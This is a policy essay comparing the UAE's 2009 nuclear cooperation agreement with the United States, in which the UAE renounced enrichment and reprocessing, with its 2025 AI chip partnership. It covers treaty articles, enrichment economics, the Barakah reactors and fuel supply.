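# The UAE's 2009 Nuclear Agreement and Its AI Campus Deal: Giving Up Capability in Return for Access

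## The two agreements and the bargain they are said to share

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made two agreements with the United States about technologies that the United States tightly controls. In 2009, the UAE committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent nuclear fuel on its territory, and gained American civil nuclear cooperation. In May 2025, it accepted security conditions on advanced American AI chips and gained access to them for a planned 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials cite the nuclear agreement as proof that their country can protect sensitive American technology. The comparison draws on the idea of a capability-for-access bargain, in which a state gives up, or accepts limits on, a technology of its own in return for supply from a state that has it.

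### Reactor fuel and weapons material

Most power reactors need uranium with a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium has. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, while the common light-water reactor needs roughly 3 to 5 percent. To raise that share, a conversion plant turns the uranium into a gas, and an enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges, which gradually separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into solid pellets and loads them into fuel rods.

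The same centrifuges can enrich the uranium further, to the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer. More than half of the separating work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor, so a country with a working commercial enrichment plant is much closer to a bomb than one would expect from its electricity program. Reprocessing raises a similar problem. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a weapon. A country that buys its fuel abroad and leaves the spent rods intact can run reactors for decades without either kind of plant.

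The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the UAE joined in 1995, forbids all but five states to acquire nuclear weapons and affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy. It does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, but it does require safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that, in practice, standard safeguards confine inspectors to facilities and activities that the government has declared. The Additional Protocol, which states conclude voluntarily, gives the agency more power to look for undeclared facilities and activities. By September 2026, 160 countries had signed a protocol and 146 had one in force.

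### The nuclear agreement of 2009

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a framework agreement, known as a "123 agreement", before the United States exports reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel to a country. The agreement permits this trade but doesn't guarantee it, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license the exports. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement, which can then take effect unless a resolution of disapproval has become law. The act also lists nine conditions, one of which is that the partner get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material the United States supplied. A partner could meet all nine conditions and still enrich uranium from elsewhere in its own plant.

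The UAE went further and renounced both activities on its territory. In his message to Congress, printed with the agreement's text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), President Obama described this as the first such obligation any American partner had accepted in an agreement of this type. State Department spokesman P. J. Crowley called the result "the gold standard" at a briefing in August 2010, and the name remained in use, though Kerr and Nikitin note that the Obama administration generally avoided it.

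Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the UAE's foreign minister, Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, signed a first version of the nuclear agreement on 15 January 2009, days before the Bush administration left office. The two governments then reopened the text. Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg and the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, signed the final version on 21 May 2009, and it entered into force on 17 December, when the governments exchanged diplomatic notes.

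The UAE wanted nuclear power to meet rising demand for electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, Emirati officials expected to need 40 gigawatts of capacity by 2020, up from 16. They judged domestic gas insufficient and oil too valuable as an export to burn at home, and they thought solar and wind could cover 6 or 7 percent of peak demand. They did not publish the cost and energy data behind these figures. The United States wanted the agreement to set an example. Obama's message said it could serve as a model for other countries in the region, where Iran's enrichment program was already drawing wide attention. South Korean contractors later built four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi city. The reactors meet a quarter of the country's electricity needs, according to the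 UAE Embassy's *The “Gold Standard” UAE-US Partnership for Secure Nuclear Energy* (2025).

### The AI partnership of 2025

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centers to train AI models and run them for users. The American firm Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the rules single out chips by performance thresholds. If a rule covers both the chip and the destination, the seller needs an export license from the department, which can refuse it or attach conditions.

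Those licenses came to matter a great deal to Abu Dhabi because Biden-era rules required government approval for all sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The fear was diversion, in which controlled goods, or their use, pass to a party the supplier has not approved, in this case China. Members of Congress had raised much the same worry about Iran over the nuclear agreement. They introduced a bill to require Obama to certify, before the agreement took effect or related exports went ahead, that the UAE had tightened its export controls and acted against illicit trade with Iran.

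On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus at the Qasr Al Watan palace in Abu Dhabi. The two governments also announced a framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its public text, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a four-paragraph press release that names no signatories. It commits the United States to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", starting with a 1-gigawatt data center, and refers to "robust US security standards". It also promises smoother handling of Emirati investment in the United States and sets up a working group. The text is thin compared with the nuclear agreement, which has numbered articles and was reviewed by Congress. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported that, on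 the day of the unveiling, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party introduced a bill to require location verification for advanced chips.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building the campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the UAE's "national AI champion", and Just Security calls it state-run. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. American firms will help operate the site. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the site's computing power is reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the companies with the largest cloud data centers) and approved cloud providers. At its full 5 gigawatts, the campus would draw nearly as much power as the four 1,400-megawatt reactors at Barakah can produce.

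According to Just Security, Gulf governments hoped to make the region a third center of AI, after the United States and China, with chips good enough to train their own frontier models. The American side wanted money and market share. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Gulf deals as pairing Gulf funding with American technology. It quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as wanting "the entire world" to run on American AI.

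The security conditions are called the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical and cyber protections, audits and government oversight for approved UAE organizations that acquire controlled American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, thought such an arrangement would deal with diversion easily. The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, quotes him as proposing to "trust but verify" and saying that AI hardware is too big to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase. That addresses only physical smuggling. A Chinese company can also use a server in Abu Dhabi by renting time on it over the internet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls alone provide no way to check who uses a chip after the sale. Chips have no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors, so any checking has to come from the deal itself.

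### What makes a deal a capability-for-access bargain

The definition has three parts. The recipient accepts a limit on a technology it has or could develop. A state that has the technology supplies something the recipient wants. Each side does its part because the other does.

Suppose an invented country, Marenda, has a small rocket program and wants to put satellites in orbit. Rockets that launch satellites can also carry warheads, so a larger power offers Marenda guaranteed launches if it closes the program. If Marenda agrees, the two countries have made a capability-for-access bargain. Three other kinds of arrangement superficially resemble it.

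Marenda might make an ordinary purchase, paying only money for the launches. It would keep its engineers and could still fly its own rocket next year.

Or Marenda might buy an imaging satellite and promise never to use it for aiming missiles or to share the pictures with a third country. The promise restricts only what Marenda does with that satellite. It can still build a better one at home and use it as it pleases. Export lawyers call such a promise an end-use condition, and much of the trade in sensitive goods carries one.

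Finally, Marenda might get its launches because it is an ally that hosts the larger power's navy and faces the same enemy. In this case the larger power doesn't ask about Marenda's rocket program, and would keep providing launches whether Marenda closed the program or doubled it.

The 2009 agreement fits the definition almost word for word. Its preamble records the UAE's commitment to renounce enrichment and reprocessing in favor of "long-term commitments for the secure external supply of nuclear fuel", and the American intent to support the markets that would supply that fuel. The AI partnership fits less well. Its published text does not require the UAE to renounce anything, and the Regulated Technology Environment, as the ambassador describes it, governs organizations that acquire American technology. On its face, the partnership resembles Marenda's satellite rather than its rocket program.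 The UAE may have given up something else to reach the deal, such as freedom to work with Chinese suppliers. If it did not, the two agreements are different kinds of transaction.

### Who compares them

Al Otaiba, who signed the nuclear agreement in 2009 and was still ambassador in 2026, has made the comparison most persistently. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), issued two weeks after the unveiling, he said of the new security rules that "this is nothing new", and cited as precedent the nuclear program, with its strict safeguards, and the American weapons his country operates. He went further in an off-the-record talk to executives on 25 February 2026, drawing "a direct comparison" between the UAE's chip safeguards and its "gold standard" nuclear agreement, according to the summary in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Exports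 and Investments Surge as U.A.E. Delivers on Promises*. On 8 May 2026, at a technology fair in Washington, he said the UAE had put in place "a gold standard for securing advanced technology", but the text of his remarks, in the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026), does not mention nuclear energy.

In nuclear policy, the gold standard means that a country does without the dangerous capability, but when the ambassador applies the phrase to AI, he means that a country takes good care of what it has received. A state could meet that second standard with a million advanced chips running on its soil. The ambassador is also defending a deal, so his comparison is better evidence of how the UAE wants Washington to see the partnership than of what the partnership contains.

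Some researchers applied the nuclear model to AI before the campus existed, and for different reasons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states could import state-of-the-art chips only if their regulation of frontier AI had passed inspection by a new international agency. He likened training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the scarce input. He also argued that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in making them depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He warned that the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as large importers, "could chafe" at limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was blunter, saying that governments should treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched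 uranium".

Under Belfield's analogy between AI training and uranium enrichment, the AI partnership supplies the kind of technology that the nuclear agreement withholds. The 2009 agreement lets the United States send only low-enriched fuel, apart from small quantities of other material for uses such as samples, and forbids it to transfer enrichment plants or their critical parts. The AI partnership brings to the UAE the equipment developers use to train models. If training is like enrichment, the nuclear counterpart of the campus would be an enrichment plant in the UAE, with American companies among its operators and customers.

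Other analysts reject the nuclear model outright. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is a weapon. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as reliably as enriched uranium or plutonium. Smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Third, the value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not.

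The commentary makes these points about a worldwide regime, an "IAEA for AI", and not all of them apply to a deal between two governments. The point about withholding applies fully. A supplier can demand restraint only while the buyer cannot buy elsewhere, so every competitive Chinese chip reduces the concessions Washington can obtain. The point about degrees makes such a deal harder to write, because inspectors can establish that a country has no enrichment plant, but it is much less clear what a country would have to lack to count as having given up AI.

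### Four premises

The case for capability-for-access bargains is that a state that forgoes a sensitive technology gets more of what it wanted than it would have otherwise. For that to be true of the UAE, four conditions must be met.

1. The UAE gave up something real. It had no nuclear material under safeguards when it signed in 2009, let alone centrifuges, so what it surrendered was an option. Options can be valuable, especially across the water from Iran, but a promise not to do what one would never have done costs nothing.

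2. The United States delivered the access. A framework agreement is neither a reactor nor a chip. The main contract for the Barakah reactors went to a South Korean company, and the ambassador could announce a first delivery of chips for the campus only in May 2026, a year after the unveiling.

3. Restraint is what bought the access. There are rival explanations, and they are strong ones. The UAE hosts American forces, was already the largest American export market in the Middle East in 2009, and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Just Security adds support for Washington in the Iran war and the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner. If any of these would have been enough alone, the deal was a purchase or an alliance with some restraint attached.

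4. The terms last. A country that stays out of a technology for fifteen years cannot recover those years, while a supplier can change its export policy in an afternoon. It can also offer a neighbor more. Washington has since signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that, according to the NUS Middle East Institute's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, leaves Riyadh a viable path to enrichment. On chips the terms have moved in the UAE's favor: in July 2026, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported, Washington dropped the license requirement for the UAE government and approved companies.

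## What the UAE gave up in 2009

The UAE voluntarily renounced enrichment and reprocessing a year before it signed any agreement requiring it to do so. Its officials spent six months drafting a white paper on nuclear energy and consulted the IAEA and eight governments, including those of the United States, France, Russia and China. According to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008), the cabinet endorsed the document in March 2008 and the government made it public in April.

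In the white paper, the UAE promised not to develop either technology at home and to buy its fuel under long-term contracts. It would also consider leasing fuel, which might allow the supplier to take back the spent rods. The policy was stricter in one respect than the 2009 agreement, which would let the UAE make fuel rods from imported low-enriched uranium. Under the policy, the UAE said it would stay out of the fuel cycle altogether, apart from managing its waste. It said its aim was "a new model" for non-nuclear states to get nuclear power with the world's confidence. But the cabinet could withdraw the policy, and the memorandum of understanding in which the UAE and the United States repeated the pledge on 21 April 2008 was not legally binding.

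### Two texts in five months

The early drafts of the 123 agreement did little to strengthen the pledge. *White House Signs Nuclear Cooperation Agreement With UAE* (Wasson, 2009) describes a draft that the governments had planned to sign on 17 November 2008. That draft let the United States stop cooperating and reclaim its exports only if the UAE exploded a nuclear bomb. Howard Berman, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected that this would not keep the UAE from enriching uranium.

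On 15 December, Ambassador Al Otaiba said the agreement deserved praise as "the gold standard", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., UAE Sign Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The draft apparently did not yet contain the ban that the phrase now stands for. The State Department's spokesman used the phrase twenty months later.

The version Rice signed in January also let the United States end cooperation and take back its exports if the UAE acquired enrichment or reprocessing facilities. Negotiators had added this condition in response to Berman and Lugar. Wasson called it a binding commitment not to enrich, but the Congressional Research Service described it more accurately in March 2009 as an American right to terminate. The only direct promise was in the preamble, which recorded the white paper's policy, and critics in Congress and elsewhere doubted that a preamble was binding. On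 their reading, the UAE could have built an enrichment plant without breaking the agreement if it was willing to lose American supply.

The Obama administration closed that gap. In a memorandum of 20 April 2009, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed with the final text, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Energy Secretary Steven Chu told the president that the governments had reopened the agreement "principally to add" an explicit prohibition, which became Article 7. A text that only warned a partner of the consequences of enriching would have been a weak model for the region. Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher told Berman's committee at a July hearing that the administration also wanted a contrast with Iran (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Nuclear Cooperation with the United Arab Emirates*, 2009).

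Berman gave the committee a more practical reason to settle for good terms. France and South Korea had already concluded agreements with the UAE, and the Gulf states had the money to buy from anyone. Washington probably couldn't keep reactors out of the Gulf, but it could influence the conditions attached to them.

The penalty for enriching hardly changed between January and May. In both versions the United States could stop cooperation, demand its exports back and terminate on 90 days' notice. Berman pointed out that 123 agreements normally reserve these remedies for a nuclear test or a serious breach of safeguards. Under the January version, the UAE could have decided that enrichment was worth those consequences and gone ahead without breaching the agreement. Article 7 of the May version forbids enrichment, and it can remain in force after the agreement ends, which a right to terminate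 could not.

### What Articles 6 and 7 forbid

Under Article 6, the UAE needs American consent to enrich uranium that the United States supplied or to reprocess fuel made from it. The same applies to any uranium or fuel used in American equipment, whoever supplied the material. This is the standard consent rule of section 123.

The rule is more complicated when a reactor has suppliers from more than one country. If a reactor has no American equipment but a quarter of its fuel came from the United States, American rights cover a quarter of the plutonium it produces, under a minute attached to the agreement. If none of the fuel is American either, Article 6 gives the United States no say.

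Article 7 forbids the UAE to possess "sensitive nuclear facilities" within its borders, a term that covers plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel, make heavy water or fabricate fuel containing plutonium. (Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors are a convenient source of plutonium.) The article also bars any other activity there "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, which on a plain reading includes research and probably manufacturing centrifuges.

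If the UAE built an enrichment plant with uranium from Kazakhstan and centrifuges from another country, using nothing from the United States, Article 6 would not apply. The UAE would still breach Article 7 as soon as it possessed the plant, even if it never ran it.

The two articles also allow different exceptions. Under Article 6, the governments may agree to exceptions, but the minute requires any enrichment or reprocessing they approve to take place outside the UAE. Under Article 7, they can agree only to the examination of spent fuel, for instance to find out why a rod has failed. An enrichment plant in the UAE would need an amendment to the agreement.

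Article 7 restricts the UAE only "within its territory," so it does not stop an Emirati fund from buying a share of an enrichment company in Europe. The UAE can also have its fuel reprocessed abroad. At its request, the United States consented in advance to shipments of spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, on condition that no separated plutonium returns without further American agreement. Emirati officials had argued that giving up reprocessing would leave them with fewer ways to deal with spent fuel. The State Department agreed, and also saw an advantage in moving the material out of the Middle East. The UAE therefore gave up having enrichment and reprocessing plants at home but kept lawful access to what such plants produce, apart from the plutonium.

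### Whether the ban left other suppliers free

Article 7 does not mention where a plant or its uranium comes from, so the UAE cannot escape the restriction by changing suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (2009) reports that critics complained that the restriction did not apply to other potential suppliers, such as France. Although they were wrong about the UAE, they were largely right about France, which did not sign the agreement and has no standing to enforce it. The UAE owes this duty only to the United States.

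The UAE's agreements with other suppliers are looser. It signed one with France in January 2008, before publishing the white paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, Emirati officials later told American analysts that the agreement's preamble describes the UAE's commitment and that transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology are outside the agreement's scope. They added that all future agreements would reflect the policy.

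The British agreement of November 2010 is a fair test of that assurance, because the two governments signed it after Article 7 was in force. The text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom … and the Government of the United Arab Emirates* (2011), contains no ban on enrichment or reprocessing by the UAE, although Berman had hoped that other suppliers would copy the American one. The preamble mentions the white paper by title. Article II excludes only British cooperation on enrichment or reprocessing technology. Article VI requires British consent to reprocess material covered by the agreement, or to enrich it to 20 percent or more. Reactor fuel is well below that level, so if only the British agreement applied, the UAE could enrich British uranium for its own reactors without British consent.

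The UAE also adopted its own law in October 2009, Federal Law 6, which the State Department says prohibits enrichment and reprocessing whoever the supplier is. Emirati representatives also said that the commitment applies to every supplier. These statements are credible, but the UAE can repeal its own law. The American agreement is the only document containing the promise that is known to include a ban the UAE cannot lift by itself.

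### The right that Article 12 preserves

Article 12 of the May text seems to undo the concession in Article 7. It provides that nothing in the agreement shall affect the parties' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The phrase comes from the NPT, and many governments, including Iran's, hold that the right covers enrichment. The United States has long disputed that.

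If Article 12 overrode Article 7, the provision for which the two governments had reopened the text would have no effect. Lawyers avoid such readings where they can, and the two articles can be reconciled because having a right is different from using it. An engineer who signs a confidentiality agreement still has freedom of speech, but she has promised one employer not to use it on one subject, and she cannot cite the constitution as a defense if she breaks that promise. Similarly, the UAE keeps whatever right the NPT gives it but has promised the United States not to exercise that right on its own soil.

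Commentators at the time described the concession both as giving up a right and as a voluntary choice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S.-UAE Nuclear Agreement* (2009) said the UAE had agreed to "relinquish its right" to enrichment and reprocessing technologies. *Nuclear cooperation with U.A.E. in our interest*, an article by former defense secretary William Cohen and former senator Sam Nunn, called the decision a "sovereign choice". The treaty's language is closer to Cohen and Nunn's, since Article 4 refers to the UAE's "voluntary decision to forego" the activities.

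The distinction let the UAE tell other developing countries that it had conceded nothing about their rights, and it let the United States avoid admitting that a right to enrich exists. It also means that if the promise to Washington ever lapsed, the UAE would not need anyone's permission under the NPT to start enriching, though it would still have to accept safeguards.

### Would an enrichment plant have paid?

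The State Department judged that the UAE in 2009 had "virtually no indigenous science and technology base" in nuclear matters, so any enrichment plant was a distant prospect. One way to value the option of building one is to estimate whether it would have made money. The round figures below are for four reactors of the size the UAE later built.

| Yearly quantity | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
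| Heat | Four reactors, each producing 4 gigawatts of heat (1.4 of electricity), running 90 percent of the time | about 5,260 gigawatt-days |
| Fuel | 50 gigawatt-days of heat per tonne | about 105 tonnes |
| Natural uranium | Fuel at 4.5 percent uranium-235, leftover uranium at 0.25 percent | about 970 tonnes |
| Enrichment | Same percentages | about 720,000 SWU |

A separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of separating isotopes, which depends on the amount of uranium and how far the plant shifts its share of uranium-235. The standard formula gives each stream of uranium a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is its share of uranium-235. The work is the total value of the product and the leftovers, minus the total value of the natural uranium that went in. With these percentages, each kilogram of fuel takes about 6.9 SWU.

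World enrichment capacity is roughly 60 million SWU a year, and the UAE would need a little over 1 percent of it. Georges Besse II, a large modern plant in France, can produce about 7.5 million. A plant built only for the UAE's four reactors would be a tenth of that size.

In 2009 enrichment sold for around $160 per SWU, which would put the UAE's yearly bill at about $115 million. The four reactors would generate about 44 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so enrichment would add about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Enriching its own uranium could have saved the UAE at most that amount, and only if it cost nothing.

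The French plant cost about €3 billion, or some $550 per SWU of yearly capacity at the exchange rate of the time. If the UAE had matched that and repaid the money over 25 years at 8 percent interest, it would have needed about $52 per SWU to cover capital, before wages, electricity and maintenance. With French costs and the 2009 price, the plant looks like a reasonable investment. But the UAE would hardly have matched those costs, because it would have been building its first plant, at a tenth of the scale and with foreign staff. If its costs per unit had been three times as high, capital charges alone would have come to about $155 per SWU, nearly the whole market price.

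The price also fell, to around $40 in the late 2010s, and was still far below its 2009 level when the first Barakah reactor started up in 2020. It has since recovered to about $200, so an Emirati plant might look better today than it would have for most of the past decade. A bigger plant could have spread its costs by exporting the surplus, but it would have had to compete with established producers in a market that had too much capacity for years. A national plant would probably have lost money, and the UAE gave up very little commercially.

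### What an unused option is worth

Although small by commercial standards, such a plant could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb with less than 1 percent of its annual capacity. The work takes roughly 5,000 SWU, though the operators would first have had to rearrange the centrifuges. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2007 that a country with an industrial-scale enrichment plant could make a bomb "within a few months". Commercial accounts leave out this military potential, which is the main reason the option to enrich can be valuable to a state that never uses it.

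A government that may lawfully enrich uranium can ask for something in return for not doing so, and it can wait for a better offer. Jordan's behavior suggests that this option was worth something. Its talks with Washington dragged on through 2009 and 2010 while officials debated whether to follow the UAE or keep the possibility of enriching later. The UAE had announced that it would give up enrichment before the United States asked for a binding commitment. This weakened its bargaining position but may have helped it get an agreement quickly, particularly because Congress was worried about Iranian front companies in Dubai.

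The security argument is harder to settle. If the UAE were one day to doubt American protection, an enrichment plant would let it build a nuclear deterrent in months rather than many years. The plant would also alarm the neighbors, attract sabotage or attack, and put at risk the American protection it was meant to replace. Cohen and Nunn counted the renunciation as a gain because it cut the link between the power program and a possible weapon. For a small country that hosts American forces, I expect the dangers to outweigh the benefit in most years, but the reason to keep such an option is to have it in the years when they don't.

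An enrichment plant would be a clumsy way to insure against a fuel cutoff, because the UAE could store several years' supply of fuel for far less than it would cost to build and staff one. Under Article 4, which contains the American promise to help with fuel supply, the parties must also take the UAE's renunciation into account when they decide how much fuel it may hold.

Article 7 also affected the UAE's standing among its neighbors, to a degree that depends on what they are allowed to do. At the July 2009 hearing, Representative Ed Royce, a California Republican, said he would hate to be the American official who had to explain to a Middle Eastern country that Iran could run centrifuges "while they can have none." Six years later, the United States and five other powers accepted limited enrichment in Iran. The equal-terms clause did not help the UAE, because it covers only what the United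 States grants other states in the region through nuclear cooperation agreements, and the Iran accord was not one. The UAE had no enrichment plant and probably would not have built one, but it had agreed to be treated differently from a hostile neighbor for as long as the ban lasts.

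## What the UAE received: reactors and fuel

On 27 December 2009, ten days after the 123 agreement entered into force, the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) signed a contract of about $20 billion for reactors with a consortium led by South Korea's state-controlled Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO). The French company Areva and the American-Japanese venture GE Hitachi had also reached the final round. *U.S. and South Korean Cooperation in the World Nuclear Energy Market* (Holt 2010) cites a press report that the Korean bid was 30 percent lower than Areva's, and that Areva's was lower than GE Hitachi's. The agreement had made it possible for American companies to sell reactors to the UAE, but the UAE still needed American permission to buy them from South Korea.

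### Why a Korean plant needed American consent

The UAE ordered the APR-1400, a South Korean reactor whose design descends from an American one. In 1987 KEPCO chose the System 80, designed by the American company Combustion Engineering, as the basis for a standard Korean reactor. Combustion Engineering won the contract by agreeing to transfer its technology in full. The APR-1400 is a modified version of the System 80's successor, the System 80+. Westinghouse, which later acquired Combustion Engineering, still regarded the Korean reactors as under its license in 2010, so the sale to the UAE fell under American export controls.

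Different rules covered know-how and hardware. Westinghouse needed the Energy Secretary's authorization, under a regulation called Part 810, to share designs or send engineers. The secretary had to find, with the State Department's agreement, that the transfer would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". An American company needed the 123 agreement and an export license to ship hardware, such as the pumps that drive cooling water through the core.

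Holt reads the law as also banning transfers of know-how to a country without a 123 agreement. In practice, the Energy Department allowed some leeway, letting an American engineering company, CH2M Hill, assist the UAE before the agreement took effect. Holt expected the reactors to be approved more easily because the UAE had given up enrichment and reprocessing.

It would have been difficult for South Korea to ignore these rules. Westinghouse was a member of the consortium, and South Korea's own 123 agreement with the United States was due to expire in 2014. A dispute over the UAE's reactors would have been a bad start to the renewal talks.

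American companies lost the reactor order but still did reasonably well from it. Westinghouse expected up to $1 billion of work, about 5 percent of the contract. By May 2025, the UAE Embassy counted more than $2.75 billion in contracts for 175 American companies.

### Barakah's record

KEPCO's consortium poured the first concrete at Barakah in July 2012. The dates in this table come from *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

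| Reactor | Planned start | First power to the grid | Commercial operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barakah 1 | 2017 | August 2020 | April 2021 |
| Barakah 2 | 2018 | September 2021 | March 2022 |
| Barakah 3 | 2019 | October 2022 | February 2023 |
| Barakah 4 | 2020 | March 2024 | September 2024 |

Each reactor entered service about four years late. The builders finished the first in March 2018, but its operator wasn't ready. The UAE's nuclear regulator made over 400 adverse findings on a readiness review and did not issue an operating license until February 2020. Part of the difficulty was that Arabic and Korean speakers had to work together in English. The association does not list American export licenses or a fuel shortage among the causes.

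Work on the plant's site began in March 2011, and the fourth reactor first supplied the grid thirteen years later. The UAE Embassy is wrong to say that the plant came fully online eight years after the project broke ground. Eight years is about right for the first reactor, counting from the first concrete.

The 2009 agreement allowed the UAE to buy a nuclear plant, which it paid for largely with its own money. The construction contract was worth about $20.4 billion, much of it at a fixed price. In 2016 the owners arranged financing of $24.4 billion, which also had to cover interest, the first fuel and an allowance for inflation, so the difference between the two figures does not measure a cost overrun. Abu Dhabi's finance department agreed to lend up to $16.2 billion, and South Korea's export-import bank $2.5 billion. The US Export-Import Bank had approved $2 billion in 2012, mostly for coolant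 pumps and controls, but the association's breakdown of the 2016 loans lists no American lender.

The UAE also bought the expertise to run the plant. KEPCO owns 18 percent of the operating company, and a KEPCO subsidiary is to supply 400 qualified staff until 2030 under an $880 million contract.

The four reactors now generate about 40 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, around 25 percent of the UAE's electricity. They run at roughly 85 percent of their maximum output of about 47 TWh, close to the world average. Before Barakah opened, the UAE got over 95 percent of its electricity from fossil fuels. Nuclear power's share will shrink as demand grows unless the UAE builds more reactors, and it had not approved any by October 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates*.

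### What the United States promised about fuel

Because the UAE had promised not to enrich uranium, it needed an assured supply of fuel for its $20 billion plant. Assured supply means that fuel will arrive on time even if one seller, or that seller's government, refuses to provide it.

The strongest assurance of fuel supply is a guarantee. If the supplier's own plants can't deliver, it must find the fuel elsewhere or pay compensation. A weaker assurance is a duty to try, which the supplier meets by making a real effort, even if that effort fails. A working market protects the buyer without any government promise, because several companies in different countries want its business and it can replace one that fails to deliver.

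The United States agreed to try to keep the UAE supplied with nuclear fuel. Under Article 4(5) of the agreement, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, it "shall endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" actions to ensure a reliable supply, including timely exports of fuel. An American government that held up fuel exports for no good reason would be breaking this commitment. But Washington could often argue that a particular step was not feasible, and the UAE would have little recourse.

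If the UAE enriched uranium, the United States could terminate the agreement and demand goods back. That right covers breaches of Articles 5 to 10 but not of Article 4. If the United States stopped trying to supply fuel, the UAE could ask for talks, but an outside inquiry would need US consent.

The United States would have struggled to keep a stronger promise to supply fuel. The government had sold its enrichment company to private investors in 1998, and American power companies were buying Russian uranium. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, still met 20 percent of American demand for enriched uranium in 2024, according to *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026) from OSW, a Warsaw research center. The United States and the UAE signed a follow-up document in February 2010, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Implementing Arrangement*, but it covers training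 and information exchange, is not legally binding and adds no commitment on fuel.

The UAE relied on the market for its everyday fuel needs and looked to the IAEA as a last resort. It gave $10 million towards the agency's bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which holds about 90 tonnes, less than Barakah uses in a year.

### From the mine to Barakah

Mines sell uranium as a concentrate, a powder of uranium oxide. After conversion and enrichment, the uranium goes to South Korea, where KEPCO Nuclear Fuel makes it into fuel rods and bundles them into assemblies for shipment to the UAE. Each reactor shuts down about every eighteen months so that operators can replace more than a third of its fuel.

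ENEC can buy each of these steps from a different company. In August 2012 it announced contracts with six suppliers, which it forecast to be worth about $3 billion. The table is based on ENEC's *Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts* (2012).

| Supplier | Headquarters | Uranium | Conversion | Enrichment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenex | Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
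| Areva (now Orano) | France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urenco | Britain | | | Yes |
| ConverDyn | United States | | Yes | |
| Uranium One | Canada | Yes | | |
| Rio Tinto | Britain | Yes | | |

The contracts were to supply fuel for 15 years from 2017, enough to generate up to 450 TWh of electricity, or about eleven years of Barakah's present output. The fuel would cost about two-thirds of a cent per kilowatt-hour, before fabrication. Only one of the six suppliers was American. At least three could provide each step, so the others could replace any one of them if they had spare capacity.

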